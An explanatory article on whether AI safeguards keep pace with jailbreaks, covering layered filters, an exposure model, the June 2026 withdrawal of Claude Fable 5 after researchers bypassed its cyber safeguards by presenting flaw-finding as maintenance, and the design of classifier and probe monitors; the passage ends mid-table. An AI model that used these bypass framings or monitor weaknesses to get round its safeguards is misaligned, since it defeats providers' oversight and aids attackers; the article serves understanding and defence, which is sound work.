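# Whether safeguards and audits keep pace with circumvention of AI access controls

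## AI access controls and what keeping pace means

AI access controls limit who may use an AI system and what the system will do for them. They matter most for the large language models that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run on their own computers and offer over the internet. These models answer requests in ordinary language, write software and carry out long tasks, and many of their useful abilities can also cause harm. For example, a model that can find flaws in a program for its owner to repair can also find them for a thief to exploit. Providers therefore restrict the models, but some users find ways around the restrictions. Providers eventually learn of these gaps and repair them, while outside researchers, government institutes and auditors try to check how well these restrictions and repairs work.

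Whether repairs and checks come fast enough depends a good deal on what "fast enough" means, and people who argue about this often mean different things by the phrase.

### The layers of control

Providers use several layers of safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a typical set for a hypothetical developer. The group includes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down requests that could help someone do large-scale harm. The next layer is safety filters, smaller automated systems that look for harmful content. In this example, one filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and another checks the request and answer together. Either can block the exchange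 and log it.

Filters sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, and a provider can choose which error to prefer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's filters block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this band wider for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. For users, the margin results in false positives, where the model turns down a reasonable request. Any account of how well safeguards work has to include these false positives, since a provider could stop every bypass by blocking everything.

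Another safeguard is monitoring accounts over time. The developer in the example suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In bad enough cases, a person reviews the logs and reports the user to the authorities. A ban does little to stop someone who can open a new account a minute later, so bans depend on identity checks. Identity checks also allow trusted access, in which a provider applies fewer restrictions to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Claude Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

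The bluntest way to control access to a model is to withhold it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused general release of its new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

Stacking safeguards like this is usually called defence in depth. In *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a harmful request gets through only where the holes line up. The layers therefore help more when their holes are in different places. If three layers each stop 90% of harmful requests and fail independently, one request in a thousand gets through, but if they all fail on the same requests, one in ten does. Bengio and colleagues also warn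 of important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work outside the laboratory.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a harmless example from the social network X, users told automated accounts to disregard their standing instructions about what to post and draw a horse out of text characters instead. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) reports that for 22 months, until July 2024, one simple phrase of this kind overrode the developer's standing instructions on OpenAI's leading models.

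The horse example was harmless, but the trick behind it worked whatever the standing instructions were, and people worry about that breadth. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the safeguards team at UK AISI, contrasts it with a one-off toxic answer. He describes a universal jailbreak as a method that repeatedly yields accurate harmful information, enough to support a project that needs many exchanges with the model. Clymer and colleagues define the term more strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the model answers as if it had no restrictions. A technique that opens many topics but yields muddled answers would not meet this definition, though it might meet a looser one.

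Jailbreaks at the other end of the scale only reach into the safety margin, where the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic places narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, between the two ends. Headlines about a "jailbroken" model can refer to any of these.

### Why a patch to a model differs from a software patch

After a software maker fixes a flaw, the fix still has to reach users' devices. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) traced security fixes from Linux, on which Android is built, to Google's Pixel phones. In the eight cases where a fix arrived during the study, it took a median of 181 days, during which the public fix showed attackers where to look. A hosted model has no such delay, because the provider updates it on its own machines and every user's next request goes to the new version. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical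 developer retrains its model and filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours.

It is hard to know what to change in a model to fix a jailbreak. A programmer can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines of code. A model's behaviour is learned from data rather than written by a programmer, so, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out, its flaws are often harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. A reported jailbreak prompt is one example from a range of inputs on which the safeguards fail. Retraining the model on that prompt and similar ones changes which inputs get through, but nobody can tell exactly by how much, and a close variant may still work. Williams-King and colleagues argue that most patches target the specific attack and leave many similar ones open.

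In June 2026, Anthropic repaired a reported Fable 5 bypass with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not cover related techniques. The filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Software patches also miss variants of an attack, so the contrast with model safeguards is easy to overstate. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI agents to attack and defend software, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, the patch stopped the original attack, but the attacking agent read the patch and succeeded anyway. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not 117 independent trials. Software engineers can, however, remove a whole class of flaw by switching to a programming language that rules it out, an option that model developers mostly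 lack.

### Turning "keeping pace" into quantities

The relevant intervals have had names in software security for years. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) defines several, including vendor response time (from report to acknowledgement), time to patch (from report to fix) and the gap between the first evidence of exploitation and the first evidence of a patch.

AI safeguards can be measured in a similar way, using five quantities. Time to first bypass is how long people take to find a working jailbreak once they start trying. Time to discovery runs from when a bypass first works to when the provider learns of it, and time to fix runs from then until the patch. Time to discovery and time to fix together make up the exposure window. The fourth quantity is the share of close variants that the patch also stops, which matters most for whether the window actually closes.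 The fifth is the harm done while the window was open.

Time to discovery is probably the hardest to measure, because an attacker with a working bypass has no reason to announce it. Even for software, the records are poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered public records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation but found no vendor notification date for any of them, so they could not calculate vendor response time or time to patch. They found patch evidence for 15.7%. In 59 cases the patch evidence clearly came after the exploitation evidence, by a median of 7.6 days, but most exploitation dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw, not when attacks began. The public record for AI is thinner still. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that outsiders cannot see how quickly developers respond, and they want an independent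 body to publish the frequency, severity and time to fix of jailbreaks for each model.

*SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative. This programme gives software makers 120 days to fix a reported flaw. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome browser took 36 to 45 days in 2026. An AI provider that closes a reported jailbreak within a week is quick by these standards, but the comparison leaves out the time before anyone reported it.

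Harm can't be measured in time, and so far there are only proxies for it. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with four components: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools do, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it.

### A simple model of exposure

A little arithmetic shows how these quantities interact. Suppose new bypasses appear at random at an average rate r, and each stays open for an average time t. In the long run the average number open at any moment is

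r × t

and the chance that at least one is open is

1 − e^(−rt).

The second formula follows from the first if bypasses arrive independently and at a steady rate. The number open at a given moment then has a Poisson distribution with mean rt, so the chance that none are open is e^(−rt). Only the average open time matters, even if some bypasses last an hour and others a month.

Take one new bypass a month, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and a month of 30 days.

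| Average time open | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 0.70 | about 50% |
| 2 days | 0.07 | about 6% |

So a provider that takes three weeks over each bypass is exposed about half the time, even though it fixes every one of them.

If the 21 days in t consist of 19 days before the provider notices the bypass and 2 days of repair, even an instant repair only lowers the chance of being exposed from 50% to 47%. Nearly all the improvement has to come from noticing sooner. Poor patches also prolong exposure. Suppose the provider closes each bypass in 2 days, but each patch has a 90% chance of missing a close variant that takes another 2 days to find and close. The average exposure is then 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 days, and the chance of being exposed goes back up to about 49%. On these assumptions, a quick patch that rarely covers the variants protects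 about as well as a slow patch that does cover them.

The model's results depend considerably on its assumptions. It assumes that bypasses arrive independently, which is probably untrue, since one published technique inspires others and a new AI model is likely to attract a burst of attempts. At the same average rate, clustering makes quiet periods longer and bad periods worse. The model assumes that work on one bypass never delays work on another, which would fail if reports came in faster than the safeguards team could handle them. It also counts every bypass equally, though a universal jailbreak and a brief intrusion into the safety margin are hardly comparable, so it is best applied separately to each grade of severity.

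### Three standards of success

The strictest standard is that no bypass exists. Hardly anyone who works on the problem thinks current models meet it. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though its experts now need much longer to find them in some models. Testing cannot establish that a model meets the standard, because a search that finds no bypass may have missed one. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found numerous universal jailbreaks in two leading models and none in two others, one of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak that got that same model to help with cyberattacks.

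A more forgiving standard is that the provider closes bypasses before they lead to serious harm. Davies (2025), in *Safeguards in 2025+*, thought that preventing jailbreaks forever would probably be too hard, and that finding and mitigating them quickly looked more tractable. The speed required depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit because the simulated novice attackers need a long time to carry anything out, so a response within one month was soon enough. The settings are hypothetical, and Clymer and colleagues say that one month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

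The remaining standard is economic: bypasses may exist, so long as they cost more than most attackers will pay. Clymer and colleagues put this in a formula. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a person would get through per hour on a model with no safeguards, and E(n) the total time that person must spend evading safeguards to get n requests answered. Then

p_after(n/Q + E(n)) = p_before(n/Q)

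where p is the chance of causing the harm after a given amount of time, with and without safeguards. The safeguards leave the attacker's chance of success where it was and push it further off. If a project would take 100 hours with free use of the model and evasion adds 300, only people prepared to spend 400 hours get as far. The developer then estimates how many such people there are.

This standard and the previous one are linked. Finding a jailbreak may take someone weeks, but once it is published, others need almost no time or money to use it. The barrier then holds only if the provider closes the bypass soon afterwards. This is why the developer in the example also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend.

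A model can meet one standard and fail another. If a bypass takes an expert hundreds of hours and stays open for a year, the model fails the first standard but may meet the third. If any teenager could find the bypass but the provider closes it within the hour, the model may meet only the second. Anthropic issued its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* in June 2026, when the government ordered restrictions over a reported bypass. The statement openly gives up the first standard because Anthropic suspected that no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance. It defends the model on the other two, saying that Anthropic had aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive and to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly.

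## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic published that statement on 12 June 2026, the day it took Fable 5 offline for every user. It had released the model three days earlier, and it restored access on 1 July with a new safety filter. Unusually for a bypass of AI safeguards, every stage is on the public record, and some events are timed to the hour. The government and Anthropic disagreed throughout about how serious the bypass was and whether the company had refused to fix it.

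### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 came out on Tuesday 9 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared at 1 p.m. Washington time, which gives a rough time for the release. When the model's filters block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's early data showed that at least 95% of sessions ran without a handover.

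Agencies within the US Department of Commerce had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before launch, according to people close to the matter quoted in a Financial Times report that The Irish Times ran as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Testers had also found weaknesses by then. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites Anthropic's own documentation that UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step work within days.

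Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day and said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models.

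Other reports differ on some of this. The Irish Times put Jassy's conversation on Friday. Nolan's (2026) *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* quotes one of Politico's sources as saying that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

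An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a national security threat, but was given no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. The National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed Amazon's findings, Digital Today reported, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

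The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs extra export licences. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. US export rules also treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, so the order covered many residents and some of Anthropic's staff. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it cut off everyone.

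The government seems to have wanted a total shutdown regardless of the missing nationality check. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei rang the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### What the bypass produced

Anthropic wrote in its 30 June account that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Its statement on the night of the shutdown had mentioned only a small number of minor flaws that were already public.

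Anthropic had shown Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but did closely related work when the researchers presented it as ordinary maintenance. The researchers then turned the output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts for testing whether the repairs worked. Such a script may have to attempt the attack that the repair is meant to prevent, so these scripts and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may well be the same thing.

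Anthropic tested whether weaker models could match these results. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from its smallest and cheapest line of models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but a group of cybersecurity experts, including Moussouris, also argued in an open letter to the administration that other leading models had the same issue.

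### The dispute over severity

David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, made the administration's case in a post reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He wrote that the guardrails separated a consumer product from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had lobbied to have regulated as a cyberweapon. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed them. Officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, so they issued the order "reluctantly". An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

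Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It wrote on 12 June that the government had so far offered only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. It later said the bypass was within the safety margin. People close to the company also denied that it had refused to fix anything. The known timings fit both versions. Anthropic kept the model online past the 90-minute deadline while arguing that the problem was minor, which officials could take as a refusal and the company as a discussion.

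Anthropic judged the bypass by its output and saw little added danger, since weaker models could produce the same output. The administration was more concerned that someone had got past Fable 5's filters. Officials told Axios that they did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed Mythos. On that view, it hardly matters that Claude Haiku can write the same demonstration, because the worry is what Fable 5 might do next for someone who has bypassed its filters.

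Whether that worry was justified depends on whether the technique would also have worked on harder targets. If Moussouris described the paper correctly, Amazon's tests could not settle this, because the flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers. Finding such flaws is weak evidence of how the model would do against well-defended software whose flaws are unknown. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the opposite, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The two published descriptions of Amazon's paper do not support that claim, though neither covers what the other five companies found.

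Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the behaviour was a bypass. People who defend software need a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she considered this the most valuable thing AI could do for them. She said the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because any attempt would make the model worse at defence. Her view should be treated with some caution because Anthropic had picked her as a reviewer, although she also sat on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department.

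CNAS took no side on severity but criticized the government for having no institutional process for judging it. It proposed that the NSA and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from several developers before anyone decides on a response. The public argument in June lacked evidence from tests of variants.

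Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House hearing in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He also confirmed that the order had no interagency review, which he said the rules did not require for letters of this kind. If the evaluation began with Jassy's call, officials had about a day to do it.

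### The new filter

Anthropic trained the new filter to recognise the reported behaviour, and it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company said, the model might give information too sparse to help an attacker. When the filter blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. So someone who tries the technique on Fable 5 today may get help from Opus 4.8, a somewhat weaker model, unless that model's own safeguards block the request. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the blocked behaviour was never dangerous, but it also means the filter probably did very little to hinder attackers on the tasks in Amazon's paper. Its security value lies in harder tasks, where Fable 5 would do better than Opus 4.8.

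Anthropic admitted that ordinary programmers were getting more false positives. The company promised to refine the filter over the following weeks but did not say how large the increase was, so outsiders cannot compare it with the 95% of sessions that ran undisturbed at launch. Moussouris's prediction was about half right. Anthropic did block the technique, contrary to what she expected, but doing so made the model less useful for finding and fixing faults, as she had predicted.

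CAISI's verdict on the result is known mainly from what others have said. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and pressed for more. Both accounts can be true, because safeguards may be strong in general and still fail against one technique. If CAISI also thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though, its assessment gives little support to the idea that they were unfit for release.

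### Where the nineteen days went

The main intervals, in Washington time, were as follows.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to order | 9 June, about 1 p.m. | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | about 76 hours |
| 90-minute demand to shutdown | 12 June, 1 p.m. | 12 June, about 10 p.m. | about 9 hours |
| Order to shutdown | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | 12 June, about 10 p.m. | under 5 hours |
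| Order to partial approval of Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June | 14 days |
| Order to lifting of all controls | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
| Fable 5 unavailable | 12 June | 1 July | about 19 days |

If the technique worked from the moment of release, it was usable for about 81 hours, until Anthropic withdrew the model, well before any accepted patch existed. Some of those hours passed after Amazon had told Anthropic about the technique, but no public account dates that first report. It is also unclear whether anyone misused the bypass. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used it, but did not say on what evidence. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so in principle it could have searched everything since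 launch for earlier uses of the technique.

The 18 days between the order and its withdrawal are harder to divide into stages. Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning. That suggests a first version of the repair existed within days, although the official was describing the other side's position. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working towards a deal that would include a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. At some point during the 18 days, CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes and the company made more. The published accounts don't give a date for either version of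 the filter.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of approved organisations and to the company's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes his letter, in which he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He also kept the right to change the list at any time. The approval depended at least partly on who would use the model, so no filter for the general public could have decided it.

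Fable 5 was held back for four more days while the heads of various agencies approved the changes one after another. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to terms that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to DW's report on his letter. Anthropic also offered the government staff and computing power for joint research, earlier access to new models, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One source told Axios that the episode had involved far more agencies than a single technical issue normally would.

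So the repair took at most 18 days, and possibly much less. Security experts had told the Financial Times to expect this type of problem to take weeks of research and development. Once the controls ended, Anthropic restored access on its own services in a day, so redeployment accounts for almost none of the delay.

### How far the case generalises

This single case shows that outside researchers can get past safeguards within about two days of release, even after testers have spent thousands of hours on them. It also shows that a provider can withdraw a widely used model in under five hours, and then in less than three weeks build a filter against a particular technique that satisfies two government agencies.

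This case doesn't show how long these steps usually take, and there is reason to think it was unusual. A friendly company found the bypass and reported it at once, whereas one found by an attacker might have stayed open for months. Anthropic also had more reason to hurry than a provider normally has, because its best product was offline, and it had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

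The government was reacting to more than the bypass. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over a separate contract dispute, though officials denied any connection. The same bypass in another company's model might have led only to a quiet patch. The order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although in Anthropic's tests that model could do everything in Amazon's paper.

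It is also unknown whether the shutdown prevented any harm, since nobody can observe what users would have done with Fable 5 during the weeks it was unavailable. But defenders who had begun using the models to repair software had to stop, and the European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, had to assess what the order meant for its citizens. In Nolan's report, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers may tell the government less about their models in future after seeing a disclosed weakness lead to a ban.

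## How safety filters on a deployed model work

In June, Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5, which already had several other checks between a user's request and the model's answer. A filter on requests checks only the question, a filter on answers checks the text as the model produces it, and a review of logs can cover weeks of conversations, so they miss different things.

### The path of a request

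If a user asks Fable 5 to look for security flaws in a program, the model's refusal training may lead it to decline. This refusal needs no extra system and draws on everything the model has learned from the conversation. But because the same model does the work and decides whether to do it, a prompt that misleads the model about the work's purpose also defeats the check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, since OpenAI builds its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts with attacker models aimed at its earlier models.

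One safety filter checks the user's request, but it fails when the wording doesn't reveal the purpose. Another checks the answer while the model writes it. Because users see the text as it appears, this second filter has to decide whether to block an answer before it is complete, and it can't take back what the user has already read.

If either filter blocks the exchange, a weaker model takes over. At launch, Anthropic used this switch for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 with its filters on performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.8, the model it switched to. When the company set the filters to block outright, Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the filters.

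Log review is the last safeguard, and it can catch misuse that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for keeping data for 30 days, since the most sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this retention hard to accept. Anthropic is therefore building a version in which customers can store the logs themselves and automated systems send warnings to the customer's staff. That should work well against an outsider with stolen credentials, whom the customer wants to catch, but less well if the customer is misusing the model. Until this version is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with no data retention. By Anthropic's reasoning, misuse spread across their sessions will be hard to detect in the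 meantime. Log review also happens after the model has answered, so it can stop further misuse but can't take back earlier answers.

### How a filter learns what to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's method for building filters. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is permitted and what is prohibited. A language model then writes many example requests and answers, some permitted and some prohibited, and the researchers train a smaller model to tell the two kinds apart. The permitted examples matter as much as the prohibited ones, because a filter trained only on weapons questions might learn to block all of chemistry.

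The method makes the rules fairly easy to change. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block over several weeks. Staff rewrote the constitution to detail harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, switches to the weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85%. The company says the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, a much less precise claim than the 85% figure. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remains blocked, and those requests now go to Claude Opus 5.

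A filter trained this way may misjudge a request that looks unlike its training examples, and the people who write the rules can't foresee every way of asking.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The 2025 system used one filter for requests and another for answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that it added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which limited its practical use. They also found that the filter on answers never saw the request, so it could miss answers that look harmless unless read alongside the request.

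The proposed remedy is an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the request and then checks the answer alongside it, in small batches as the answer appears. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair of filters because a larger model now read every answer.

To reduce the compute required, the researchers split the work between two filters. A small filter reads all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to a larger, more accurate one. Because the small filter only refers exchanges and never refuses them, many false alarms are acceptable. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this arrangement used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The newer version of the larger filter accounts for a threefold saving by itself, so splitting the work explains only part of the reduction. The small filter accounted for about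 77% of the remaining compute because it still had to read all the traffic.

The final design replaces the small filter with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model has already calculated. As a language model handles each token (a word or part of a word), it produces a long list of internal values called activations. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds them up and turns the total into a probability of harm:

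p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models. For each token, a probe on the version with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations. Running a separate filter the size of the version with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

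Training the probe was harder than this formula suggests. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Two conversations may open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. The researchers therefore gave each position t in the text a weight of

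exp(z_t) ÷ Σ exp(z)

where z_t is the probe's raw score, w · a + b, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all positions. Errors count most where the score is high, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is heavily penalised, which is appropriate because a single alarm can cut off the rest of an answer. The averaging keeps one odd word from triggering the probe.

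On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a filter that needs much more compute. The mistakes of the probe and that filter also overlapped less than those of two ordinary filters, and combining the probe with the filter worked better than using either alone. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

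In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter. For these exchanges, the system multiplies the probe's raw score by 0.55 and the larger filter's by 0.45, then compares the sum with a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 and compared it with their earlier designs.

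| Design | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Red-team attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

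The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the separate filters in this comparison use about as much compute as the 2025 system did, the final system adds a little under 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The new design accounts for less of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% than it might appear, because the researchers' rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

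The attempts in the table came from a bug bounty. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and tried to find one technique that would get the model to answer all of them. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round. A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from an unprotected model's answers. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* include technical depth and concrete steps as criteria, along with coverage of those points. An answer counted if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score, and a bypass counted as serious if it worked on more than five questions. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to bypass the final system. One participant found a serious bypass after 30 hours, but nobody found one that worked on all eight questions.

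The evidence for the savings is much stronger than the evidence for better security. At the previous design's rate, participants would have found between one and two serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that the probe helped. Pooling the three newer designs gives firmer evidence. Participants found 8 serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This comparison is still rough because the questions and payments changed between rounds.

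A bounty also tests a filter only against the people who take part. No participant found a bypass that worked on all eight questions for the design with a small and a larger filter, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The time independent testers take to find a bypass is a better guide to how long such filters resist attack.

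Some bypasses also make the model's answers worse. Two bypasses that worked on the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between those results suggests that an attacker could look for bypasses that reduce performance less. Software faults can also let harmful requests through, however accurate the filter is. During development, the researchers found that ordinary bugs in the surrounding systems sometimes worked as jailbreaks.

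### The threshold and the safety margin

A filter produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and only a better filter can reduce both kinds of error. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that each filter would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Using the same refusal rate made the designs easier to compare, but it doesn't establish which threshold a provider should use.

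Anthropic chose a low threshold for Fable 5, which gives the wide safety margin described earlier. It has since published the four categories of cybersecurity use that its filters are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
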